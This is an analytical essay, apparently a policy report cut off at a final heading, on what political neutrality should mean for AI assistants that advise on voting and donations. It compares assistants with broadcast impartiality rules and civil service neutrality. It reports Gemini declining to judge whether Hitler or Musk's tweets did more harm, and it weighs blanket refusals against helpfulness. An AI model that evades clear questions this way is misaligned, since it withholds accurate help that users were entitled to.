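# What political neutrality should mean for AI assistants that advise on voting and political donations

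## What do people ask of assistants, and what could "neutral" mean?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and can sometimes also act for its user. People now consult these assistants before elections, and the companies that make them promise political neutrality, which loosely means not favouring one side of a political contest. It is much less clear what that promise requires of a company when a user asks whom to vote for or where to send political donations.

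Before the 2026 primary in Los Angeles, a voter named Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor, who describes herself as a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude gave her voter guides and an account of each race. For mayor, she wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, who briefly looked likely to reach the two-candidate general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. The story comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of July 2026. Claude recommended a candidate only once Taylor's request included her politics and an aim.

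Estimates of how common such exchanges are depend a good deal on how the pollster words the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from February, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) cites a survey by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which one American in five already asks ChatGPT about politics. Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of adults in October were asking chatbots about the coming midterms. According to a local news summary of the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of that group wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted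 suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% amounts to about 3% of all adults who had gone to a chatbot for roughly the kind of help Taylor wanted. The margins of error are wide, but that is still several million people.

In March, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of Americans were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help pick a candidate. Undecided voters, whom advice might be expected to sway, seem less interested than partisans. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports on a May poll of registered voters by the firm Change Research, in which 15% of all respondents, but only 9% of those undecided between the parties, thought they would use a chatbot to learn about candidates. However, 60% of adults in the February Pew survey read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people will read a model's account of an election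 without opening a chatbot.

Every AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. In post-training, the company trains the model further on example answers and on ratings of its answers, which can instil habits such as declining to name a candidate. The company also places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Many assistants can also search the web and write answers from the pages they retrieve. Any of these stages can introduce an unintended political lean. In Japan, for instance, Hall and Sho Miyazaki found that models overwhelmingly directed left-leaning test voters to the Communist Party, perhaps because that party's newspaper is free to read while other newspapers block AI companies.

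### From polling places to payments

The easiest requests, such as where to register, when the primary is or how to vote by post, have one right answer. States United, an American organisation, put such questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries for *AI and Elections* (2026). In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026 the researchers found no errors in 402 answers, though only 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the state's official election website. That result may not hold outside the three states tested in that round, since McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong on the eve of the midterms. For these requests, neutrality mostly means giving voters in conservative and liberal counties equally good answers.

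Even comparing candidates requires choosing which candidates and issues to include, and whose account of the candidates' records to trust. Hall criticizes a comparison that GPT-5.4 wrote for a congressional primary in Florida because it took the campaigns at their word. When a candidate said he cared about affordability, GPT-5.4 reported that he did, without checking his voting record.

Voting advice applications, websites that compare a voter's answers to a questionnaire with the parties' positions, have existed in Europe for decades, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had over 21 million users in 2021. Everybody who uses one of those sites answers the same questions, whereas the user of an assistant chooses the criterion and the model interprets it. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in his primary was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it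 to rely on the candidates' voting history, and then suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. Johnson was chagrined at how easy it had been, and he was "not sure that everything was correct".

Then there is the bare question, "whom should I vote for?", which comes with no standard to judge by. Any name in the answer would rest on values that the model had brought along itself. When Hall tried a version of it, GPT-5.4 declined to recommend, gave procedural facts about the election, and offered to compare the parties with his values. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) has a similar reply to a voter in West Virginia: ChatGPT should not tell him how to vote, but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose. (How often assistants refuse outright is a matter for measurement, and the rates vary.)

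Tactical voting is in one way easier than the bare question, because the user has supplied an aim. But the answer depends on a forecast, so the user needs accurate polling more than even-handedness. In a primary that sends the top two candidates on, a vote for someone already sure to advance does nothing to keep a third candidate out. If Bass was safe, the way to block Pratt was to vote for Raman, and Claude's advice to Taylor was wrong given her aim. If Bass was in danger, or if Taylor cared most about who would beat Pratt later, the advice may have been right. Bass and Raman both advanced.

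Donors have much the same question as tactical voters but face fewer limits. They can support contests in which they have no vote, and one donor can give a thousand times what another gives. An assistant that advises them has to estimate which races are close and which organisations spend money well, in order to help one side. Hall points out in an earlier essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, that assistants are turning into agents that act on a user's behalf, and an agent that makes the donation has itself moved money to a campaign.

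### Aim, procedure and effect

An assistant is neutral in aim if its makers do not intend any side to gain, neutral in procedure if it applies the same rules to every side, and neutral in effect if no side gains. People switch between these senses, often within a sentence, but an assistant can easily be neutral in one sense and not in another.

At the time of States United's early 2026 tests, at least nine people had declared for governor of Arizona. When the researchers asked who was running, every prose answer they collected left out some of the candidates. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Google meant to hurt those candidates, so the answers seem neutral in aim. They were arguably neutral in procedure too, if the rule was something like "name the people whom the sources mention" and it applied to every candidate. But the effect favors well-covered candidates over obscure ones. Yamil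 Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably do benefit candidates who are louder in the local press and on social media. A company could make the effect more neutral by giving obscure candidates extra space, but the procedure would then be less neutral, because it would treat candidates by different rules.

Conversely, if a company built its assistant to help one party but the answers persuaded nobody, the assistant would be neutral only in effect.

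If Taylor followed Claude's mayoral advice, it was not neutral in effect, because Bass gained a vote. Nothing in the story suggests that Anthropic wanted Bass to win. Taylor's conversation alone can't show whether the procedure was neutral. We would also need to know whether Claude would have helped a Republican who wanted to get Pratt into the general election as specifically and as readily. Researchers can check this with a paired-prompt test, in which they make the same request twice with the political sides swapped.

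### Facts and values

Some political disagreements are about facts, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves or whether immigration lowers wages. Hall wants an adviser to report the evidence on these questions even when the user won't like it. No study can settle how much individual liberty should count against collective welfare, so on that question he wants the model to explain the trade-off and leave the choice to the user. He writes that "neutrality and truth are not the same thing". His example of confusing them is from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done society more harm, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide.

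The distinction is useful, but somebody has to apply it, and Hall concedes that it is enormously difficult to decide when the evidence on a question is settled. An accurate answer can also favor one party. If tax cuts do not pay for themselves, saying so hurts whichever party campaigns on the claim that they do. A company therefore cannot promise both accuracy and neutrality of effect, but it can promise accuracy and neutrality of procedure if it holds both sides' claims to the same standard of evidence.

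### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. Some of their reasons are philosophical. A commitment to neutrality already endorses some values, such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate view between left and right is also a position. Inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a decision-maker's intent can't be fully known. Their other reasons are technical. The people who wrote the training text and rated the answers had leanings, which the model picks up. A model also generates text partly by chance, so one that is neutral on average can still lean in a particular conversation.

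These arguments challenge different claims about neutrality. The one about silence concerns effect, and it seems right. The lack of a midpoint is a problem for an assistant that answers every question with a centrist opinion, but not for a rule of equal help to left and right. A company can value tolerance and still not favour a candidate for mayor, and Fisher and colleagues allow that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the underlying values. The problem of certification is about proof, and if anything it is a reason to examine procedure most closely, because outsiders can test procedure by swapping the sides, while they cannot see intentions and can rarely trace effects. I think the technical points also matter for procedure, because they mean that equal treatment will be approximate.

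The same paper argues that companies should not give up on neutrality. It borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, proposes eight ways to approximate it, and scores them on five qualities: utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | What it lacks, by their scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Not answering | Utility, user agency |
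| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related information that does not answer the question | Clarity, user agency |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Setting out all the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks | User agency |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
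| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's leanings | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Each technique in the list offers either safety (avoiding harm to the user and others) or user agency (the user's freedom to get the information they choose), but not both. The scores are coarse judgements, but the trade-off is hard to avoid, because an assistant that gives Taylor her recommendation also has to give other people theirs, including people whose politics are based on false beliefs.

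Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing among the single-answer techniques. "Where can I vote?" leads directly to a plain answer. "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is harder to place because its path depends on how the designer interprets the tree's questions, so the designer again has to sort facts from values.

Uniform neutrality scores best, and it is the closest of the eight to neutrality of procedure. Fisher and colleagues write it as $M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$, meaning that the system M gives about the same answer to a question x whether the information it holds about the user is K or L. They think it falls short when somebody wants a personal recommendation, such as a candidate. Whether it does depends on what goes into K. If Taylor's politics are background information about her, a uniform assistant must ignore them, and she is left with the refusal.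 If they are part of her question, then x itself has changed, and the assistant can give her and a Pratt supporter different names while applying the same rule to both. Hall advises builders to use the values a user declares and never to infer them, which is a workable place to draw the line. Taylor had told Claude what she wanted, whereas an assistant that guessed at progressive politics from a Los Angeles address and recommended Bass on that basis would break uniform neutrality.

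## What do impartiality rules require of broadcasters?

Broadcasters have worked under neutrality rules for decades, so there is a record of what such rules require and where they cause problems. Britain's rules are unusually detailed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, licenses television and radio stations and can fine them for breaching its Broadcasting Code.

Ofcom's *Section five* (2021), the part of its Code on impartiality, requires "due impartiality". Impartiality means not taking sides, and "due" means appropriate to the programme and its topic, so broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or represent every argument. How much balance they owe depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster has told viewers what they are getting. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* required the regulator's rules to make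 clear that due impartiality does not mean "absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles". Such rules would not have required a British broadcaster to avoid choosing between Hitler and Elon Musk's tweets, as Gemini did.

News on any subject must be duly impartial. Other programmes must be duly impartial on political and industrial controversies and current public policy, but a broadcaster can achieve this over a series instead of in a single programme. The programmes in the series must be editorially linked, deal with related issues within an appropriate period, and aim at a similar audience. The duty is stricter on "major" matters, generally those of national importance. Broadcasters must include an appropriately wide range of significant views on these matters and give them due weight, either in each programme or across clearly linked and timely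 programmes.

The definition of "major" can matter a great deal. In 2025 Good Law Project, a campaigning non-profit, complained about eleven programmes on the station Talk in which hosts and guests expressed strong gender-critical views. Ofcom decided to investigate only one. The group's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026), a High Court claim over nine of the others, argues that Ofcom split trans issues into sub-topics and then found that none of them was major. If this one-sided account is right, the method could make almost any subject minor. It would be especially lenient towards an assistant, since people often ask about one visa rule rather than immigration as a whole. The group also objects to Ofcom's position that an inaccuracy does not breach the rule against misrepresenting facts so long as the programme stays duly impartial. (News has a separate duty of accuracy.) An assistant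 that followed this principle could give balanced answers that were factually wrong.

Outside the news, presenters may express their own political views, and a "personal view" programme can be highly partial, for instance when a campaigner presents it. The broadcaster must signal this at the start and ensure that the programme or its series adequately represents other viewpoints. Presenters also may not use their regular appearances to promote their views in a way that compromises due impartiality. The company that provides the channel may not express its own opinions on politics or public policy in its programmes, except about the provision of programme services.

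### Elections

At election time, the strict rules for major matters apply to every broadcaster's coverage, and Ofcom's *Section six* (2024) adds others. From the dissolution of Parliament to the close of the poll, broadcasters must give due weight to parties and independent candidates. They must take into account evidence of past electoral support, current support or both, and also consider coverage for those with "significant views and perspectives".

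Ofcom used to keep a list of the "larger parties". After a consultation that began in 2016, its *Due impartiality and elections statement* dropped that list and left broadcasters to judge the evidence themselves, giving more weight to actual votes than to polls. Ofcom still publishes a digest of the figures, and RadioToday's *Ofcom updates election guidance for UK broadcasters* describes the one for the May 2026 elections.

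Reports on a single constituency have tighter rules. If one candidate takes part, the broadcaster must offer a place to every other candidate with significant past or current support, though the item can go ahead if any of them decline. Once nominations have closed, the report must also list every candidate and their party. On polling day, broadcasters must end discussion and analysis of election issues when the polling stations open, and they can't publish opinion polls until voting ends.

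### GB News in court

The High Court has twice reviewed how Ofcom applies the Code to GB News, a channel that employs politicians as presenters. The first case concerned two 2023 programmes in which Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, delivered breaking news, once about a civil case against Donald Trump and once about fatal attacks in Nottingham. The Code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. Ofcom extended the bar to news items inside other programmes, and treated news read by a politician as inherently partial.

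Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed both Ofcom decisions in February 2025. According to *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, she held that a programme cannot be news and current affairs at the same time, and that the bar on politicians presenting news covers only news programmes. When a politician reads news in any other programme, Ofcom has to judge impartiality on the facts of the case.

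Ofcom (2025) accepted the ruling, withdrew three other breach decisions against the channel, and promised to consult on stopping politicians from presenting news in any type of programme. Broadcasters feared a "de facto ban" on politicians presenting anything, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*. That October, Ofcom kept the rule and changed only the guidance. RadioToday's *Ofcom updates guidance on politicians presenting news* reports that an exception must now be unforeseeable and beyond the broadcaster's control. A year later, the government told Byline Times that ministers were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who present programmes, according to Mortimer (2026) in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*.

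GB News lost the second case, on 4 December 2026. In February 2024 it had broadcast an hour-long programme in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Ofcom found that Sunak had enjoyed a "mostly uncontested platform" before a general election and fined the channel £100,000. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports the channel's defence that the programme was the first of a series with different party leaders, and that Labour had put its own appearance on hold once Ofcom began to investigate. The same judge said "there was no plan B", so the channel had failed to maintain "a duly impartial outcome". She dismissed the challenge to the breach finding and refused permission to challenge the fine, as Crane (2026) notes in *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*. GB News is considering an appeal.

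GB News may well have been neutral in aim, since it had planned to give Labour the same treatment, but that wasn't enough. The judge used "outcome" to mean what the channel put on air, so she did not need to ask whether Sunak gained any votes. In this report's terms, the Code requires neutrality of procedure, and Ofcom checks it by looking at the finished programmes.

Some people think Ofcom checks too little. In October 2026 the MP Rupa Huq asked its new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, whether the regulator was too lenient with GB News. Cheshire encouraged two of the critics to "set up a left-wing version of GB News". Barnett (2026) quotes the exchange in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* and argues that Ofcom misunderstands the law. Cheshire's suggestion is what Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity, in which many systems lean different ways. The Code instead requires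 each service to be duly impartial, even if a rival channel has the opposite slant.

### The American rules

The United States once had a general duty of balance too. The fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949, required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), after a Pennsylvania station broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could make a licence holder share its frequency, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of the broadcaster.

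The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, after concluding that the growing number of outlets had removed its justification and that it discouraged the debate it was supposed to encourage. A station could avoid having to air replies by not covering controversial issues. The doctrine also required stations to cover important issues, but the FCC had rarely enforced that duty. Similarly, if a regulator required AI assistants to be balanced whenever they discussed candidates, but did not require them to discuss candidates, an AI company's safest policy would be to have its assistant refuse to discuss them.

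A narrower rule survives in section 315 of the Communications Act. A station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to every rival for the same office who asks within a week. A candidate polling at 1% has the same claim as the favourite. In 1959 the FCC applied this rule to ordinary news clips of Chicago's mayor and ruled in favour of Lar Daly, a perennial candidate. Strict equality had proved unworkable for journalism, and within months Congress exempted "bona fide" newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events.

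Talk shows came to rely on the exemption for news interviews, especially after FCC staff applied it in 2006 to Arnold Schwarzenegger's appearance on *The Tonight Show*. In January 2026 the FCC, under chairman Brendan Carr, warned that daytime and late-night shows should not assume they qualified. It then opened an inquiry into ABC's daytime show *The View*. *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reported that the show had booked fewer candidates since February, the same retreat from controversy that critics of the fairness doctrine had described.

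The dispute is partly about whether the equal time rule is itself enforced even-handedly. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr Can’t Explain Why ‘Equal Time’ Rule Doesn’t Apply* (2026), an openly hostile piece, complains that Carr has spared right-wing talk radio. Terry and Ugland (2026) discuss the same contrast between late-night television and radio in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*. Jacobson (2026) reported in *Carr’s FCC ABCs* that ABC was campaigning in June to keep the exemption for *The View*, and that Carr replied that the agency would "follow the facts and the law".

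The FCC had meanwhile ordered early reviews of ABC stations' licences, which were not due for renewal until at least 2028. On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, temporarily blocked the reviews. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she found them to be retaliation for speech the administration resented, including remarks by the hosts of *The View*. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her as writing, "This is not a close case." The injunction does not settle whether *The View* still counts as a news interview.

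### What carries over to an assistant

None of these rules covers assistants. The two sections of Ofcom's Code apply to licensed television and radio and to the BBC, including its on-demand programmes, and section 315 applies to stations. Ofcom did not try to extend the rules to assistants in its 2025 consultation, nor did the FCC in its action on talk shows. Regulators elsewhere may have proposed this, and the US government has pursued neutrality in AI as a customer. Whether the rules would make sense for an assistant depends on how far the reasons for them still hold.

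The scarcity of broadcast frequencies matters most in American law. *Red Lion* depended on it, and five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers, even though it had heard extensive argument that a few owners controlled much of the press. A few companies also run the most popular assistants, but no shortage of frequencies keeps competitors out, so newspapers look like the closer precedent. In Britain the duty comes with the licence and still applies now that the shortage has ended. GB News has to comply even though it competes with many channels. As far as Good Law Project knows, Talk now broadcasts only online, and Ofcom has said that the Code still applies to it.

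A broadcast is also public and the same for everyone, so people who think it unfair can point to the recording and complain, as 21,795 of Good Law Project's supporters did. Spencer Pratt's supporters never saw the advice Claude gave Mia Taylor on the Los Angeles mayoral race, so only she could have complained, and she had asked for it. Yet the same model answers millions of people, so a small political bias can reach as large an audience as a television programme even though no single answer looks worth a complaint. A regulator that waited for complaints, as Ofcom largely does, would miss this bias, so it would have to test the assistant directly.

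The biggest difference between broadcasters and AI assistants is who chooses the topic. Broadcasters owe balance largely because they pick the subject, the guests and the questions. When a tenant asks an assistant for the best arguments for rent control, the tenant has made most of those choices, and a reply that spends half its length on the landlords' case gives the tenant something they didn't ask for. But users usually leave some editorial choices to the model, such as which candidates to include in a comparison, and due impartiality is a fairly good standard for those.

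The Code's rules on opinion apply less clearly to an assistant. If it counts as a presenter, it could state a view as long as it also gave the alternatives, though a chatbot appears at least as regularly as any presenter. If it counts as the voice of the company that provides the service, it could state no view at all. The company seems the better comparison, since it trained the model and there is no independent journalist in between. On that reading, the assistant should decline to answer the bare question "whom should I vote for?", but it could still tell Taylor which candidate suits her aims, because the political opinions in that answer are hers.

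The halt on polling day would work badly for AI assistants. The rule presumably exists because a late claim on television can reach millions of people when there is no time left to answer it. But it would stop an assistant from helping people when they have the ballot in front of them. In California, voters receive their ballots by post weeks ahead, so a halt from the start of voting would cover much of the campaign. The ban on publishing polls would hurt tactical voters most, because they need a forecast to vote tactically.

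### Minor parties

Under the British rules, a party that won 3% of the vote at the last election and stands at 4% in the polls would get a little of a broadcaster's general coverage, probably no invitation to a constituency debate, and a guaranteed place on the list of candidates. An assistant could easily copy that when a user asks for an overview. All the prose answers that States United collected on the Arizona governor's race omitted some of the declared candidates, so they would have failed a rule like Ofcom's (which starts only when nominations close). Nine names fit on one line of text, and an assistant could also link to the official list, much as Ofcom lets a radio station that repeats a report during the day give the full list once and then send listeners to a website.

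Due weight makes much less sense when the user asks about the small party itself. Broadcasters use it to divide limited airtime, where more time for one party leaves less for the others. A full and careful answer about the party's housing policy takes nothing away from other parties, so there is no reason to make it shorter or vaguer because the party has 3% of the vote.

Even in overviews, weighting coverage by past votes tends to preserve the existing order, because coverage helps the parties that already have votes win more. Fisher and colleagues make the same complaint about inaction. A new party has no past votes to count. Ofcom reduces the problem by also allowing for current support and significant views, but this leaves the decision to an editor's judgement. The American rule avoids that judgement by treating all candidates alike, but Congress had to exempt the news from it. An assistant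 has more room than a news bulletin and could give nine candidates a paragraph each, but it would still need to tell a reader who wanted to know who might win that most of them had no chance.

### One conversation or many

Balance over a series seems a convenient standard for an assistant, since single answers vary by chance. The Code allows local radio to balance views over a wider span, requiring only that a station avoid giving undue prominence to particular people's views across all its programmes. Ofcom defines undue prominence as "a significant imbalance of views".

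However, counting views across all of an assistant's conversations would be a misleading way to measure bias. If 700 people ask for the case for one party's tax plan and 300 ask for the case for the other's, an assistant that helps them all equally well will produce 70% of its arguments for one side, because that is what people asked for. If 500 ask for each and the assistant writes strong arguments for one party and weak ones for the other, the count is even but the assistant is biased. A fair test compares the answers to matching requests, as paired-prompt tests do, and it needs many pairs because answers vary by chance.

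An assistant can also be balanced on average but unfair to each user. It might guess people's politics and recommend Democrats to some and Republicans to others, or answer the Los Angeles question with Bass half the time and Raman the other half. Its answers could come out even in total, but they wouldn't meet Ofcom's definition of a series, which requires linked programmes aimed at a like audience. Broadcasters should normally tell that audience about the link. Viewers of a series can watch the other side's programme, but a user who gets Bass can't know that the next person got Raman.

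Judging whether an assistant treats the sides alike requires looking at many conversations. But a particular user will probably see only one, so that conversation has to give them a fair overview by itself. A company that has published a policy of even-handedness, without evidence that its answers follow it, is in much the same position as GB News with the Labour programme it had not made.

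## What do neutrality rules require of civil servants?

Civil servants are closer to AI assistants than broadcasters are, because they work for someone rather than address the public. Anthropic has compared Claude to a civil servant. Governments that want a neutral civil service require officials to keep their own politics out of public view and to work equally hard for whichever party is in power. Officials can follow both rules and still be involved in politics, as those closest to ministers are when they spend their careers helping politicians get what they want.

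### Equal service

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the code of conduct for civil servants to include a duty to assist the government in office "whatever its political complexion". According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, ministers can add to the code, but only an Act of Parliament can change this minimum requirement.

*The Civil Service code*, published by the UK government, defines impartiality partly as "serving equally well governments of different political persuasions". Officials must keep the confidence of current ministers while making sure they could have the same relationship with future ones. They must not ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice or let their political views determine it. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials must not frustrate it by declining to act. An official who complains without success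 and still feels unable to carry out an instruction must resign.

Bogdanor (2026), in *The case for a non-political British civil service*, gives the example of Robin Butler, who handled economic affairs in the prime minister's office in the 1970s. Butler worked fourteen hours a day on Edward Heath's economic policies. After Labour won the February 1974 election, he worked the same hours on Harold Wilson's policies, which were completely opposed to Heath's. Bogdanor compares such an official to a barrister, who leaves the question of guilt to the jury and considers how best to present the client's case.

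In 1973, Butler worked hard for Conservative policies, and nobody wanted the effect of his work to be neutral. The neutrality was in his procedure, and it became visible only when an election changed the government, much as a paired-prompt test can show whether an AI model is neutral.

### Reticence

The UK government's *Civil Service Management Code* (2015) limits officials' own political activities. Its list covers holding party office, standing for election, canvassing, and speaking or writing publicly on political controversies, but does not include voting or donating. How much an official may do depends on grade, but nobody may do any of the listed activities on duty, in uniform or on official premises. Officials outside the most junior grades must not sound so committed to one party that they would be, or seem, unable to serve another party's ministers loyally.

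Departments should normally refuse permission for political activity only in "sensitive" posts. These include posts advising ministers and posts whose holders meet members of the public, make decisions about them, and might be recognised as party activists. The Welsh Government (2022), for example, might let an official canvass anonymously by telephone but not door to door, since the official's opinion does no harm if nobody can connect it with the office.

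### Before an election

Ministers are also party politicians, so civil servants need rules that separate government work from party work. The UK government's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) allows officials to check that a statement is factually correct and consistent with government policy. They should not devise new arguments or cost policies for the campaign, or analyse the opposition's policies. If a minister adds party politics to a draft letter, the letter should go out on party notepaper. Departments must treat all candidates equally and aim to answer their enquiries within 24 hours. Members of the public who want a comparison of the parties' policies have to ask the parties.

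The UK government's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) takes the same position on the Scottish, Welsh and English local elections. It suggests that ministers consider postponing announcements that could affect the campaigns, but warns that postponing them might itself influence the result. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant that says nothing may still have an influence.

Ministers get political help from publicly funded special advisers, whom the Civil Service Code exempts from its requirements of objectivity and impartiality. The Cabinet Office's *Special advisers* (2010) explains that having these advisers reinforces the impartiality of permanent officials "by distinguishing the source of political advice and support". Even special advisers may not use official resources for party work, and in 2024 most had to leave their posts within a week of the start of the election period.

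### The Hatch Act

The American equivalent is the Hatch Act of 1939, which restricts "political activity". The Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Act, defines this as activity aimed at the success or failure of a partisan candidate, a party or a partisan group (*Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC’s Hatch Act Enforcement*, 2024).

For half a century, the Act barred most federal employees from active campaigning, even in their own time. Congress relaxed it in 1993, and most employees may now campaign and hold party office when off duty. They may not run in partisan elections, use their official authority to affect an election, or engage in political activity on duty or in a government building. A "further restricted" group may not take part in organised party campaigning at all. According to PolicyRisk, a reference site, this group includes career senior executives,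 administrative law judges and certain law enforcement and intelligence staff.

| Group | Who is in it | Campaigning in their own time |
|---|---|---|
| UK, politically free | Industrial and non-office grades | Yes |
| UK, intermediate | Everyone between the other two British groups | With the department's permission |
| UK, politically restricted | Senior civil servants, the two grades below them, and fast-stream trainees | Never in national politics; in local politics with permission |
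| US, most employees | Most of the federal executive branch | Yes, except fundraising and running for partisan office |
| US, further restricted | Career senior executives, administrative law judges, some law enforcement and intelligence staff | No, though they may state opinions as individuals |

Both American groups may vote as they please and, in general, donate. But they may not solicit, accept or receive political contributions at any time, even from a neighbour, apart from a narrow exception for union funds. The Office of Special Counsel applies this ban even to sharing a link to a campaign's donation page. The ban is meant to prevent pressure, since it is hard to refuse a request for money from somebody who may decide on your promotion or your permit.

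The Supreme Court has twice upheld the Act's older and stricter version. *United Public Workers v. Mitchell* (1947) concerned George Poole, who operated rolling machinery at the Philadelphia mint and worked for the Democrats in his spare time. The Court held, by four votes to three, that Congress could forbid whatever it reasonably thought would harm the efficiency of the public service, and that partisan work could do so even after hours. Justice Douglas objected that Poole was an industrial worker with no influence on policy. Under the British rules, an industrial worker like Poole would have been free to take part in politics.

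In *Civil Service Commission v. Letter Carriers* (1973), the Court gave fuller reasons. Officials should carry out the law as Congress wrote it rather than as their party would like, and the public must be able to see that they do. A governing party should not be able to turn the federal workforce into a political machine. Employees should be free from pressure to do political work for the sake of their careers. Both rulings concern what Congress may forbid, so Congress remained free to loosen the rules in 1993.

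The Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act, has recently moved in the same direction. In May 2024 it banned campaign items from federal workplaces all year round. It withdrew that policy in April 2025 in *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions*, saying the ban had put too great a burden on employees' freedom of speech. As a result, according to FEDweek's *Prior Policy on Hatch Act and Workplace Items Caused Confusion, OSC Says*, an employee can display a presidential candidate's campaign mug at work only after the election. The ethics watchdog CREW complains in *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act* that the same reversal reopened a loophole through which White House staff could avoid the disciplinary process.

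During the 2025 government shutdown, many departments put banners on their websites blaming congressional Democrats, and some rewrote furloughed employees' out-of-office messages to do the same. That November, a federal judge ruled that the Education Department had violated its employees' right to free speech by presenting the message as theirs. But the Office of Special Counsel decided not to discipline the agencies and only warned them against "derogatory" messaging, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*.

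### Advocacy and service

A Treasury economist can spend a year designing a tax cut that the governing party promised, knowing that it may win that party votes. If she thinks it's a terrible idea, she can say so privately, but she must still design it well. She can't campaign for or against it at work. Neutrality rules restrict an official's own advocacy and the use of her office, but they don't stop her from serving a principal (the person she works for) who has political aims, because ministers have such aims and need staff.

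Under British doctrine, an official's decisions count as the minister's own. In the lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, the head of the British civil service traces this doctrine to a 1943 court case and calls it the core principle under which the service still operates (Romeo, 2026).

For an assistant, the restraint on advocacy means not promoting a candidate of its own. Equal service means giving equally good help to Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter, and to a supporter of the Republican she wanted to stop.

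But the comparison doesn't fully justify helping her, because an official's service doesn't extend to elections. Butler could work on Heath's economic policies but could not write his leaflets. An assistant that followed the 2024 guidance literally would also refuse to compare the parties' policies. Most of the people Pew found asking chatbots about the midterms wanted to know where the candidates stood, and such an assistant would refuse to help them.

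Whether that ban should carry over to AI assistants depends on the reasons for it. Taxpayers of every party pay for the civil service, but only the party in office can give it orders, so if officials helped with campaigns, the public would be subsidizing that party. Neither problem arises with a commercial assistant that anybody can use on the same terms. They would arise if a government department ran the assistant, or if one party got a better version. The ban is therefore weak evidence against serving partisan users, though the case for serving them still needs separate arguments.

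The ban on soliciting money carries over in part to AI assistants. Taylor had asked for links to progressive groups, and a federal employee could not have sent her a link to a candidate's donation page. But she was under no pressure, since an assistant has no power over her job and she raised the subject herself. Suggesting a donation when she asked about polling hours would be closer to what the Act forbids.

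### An official with no evenings off

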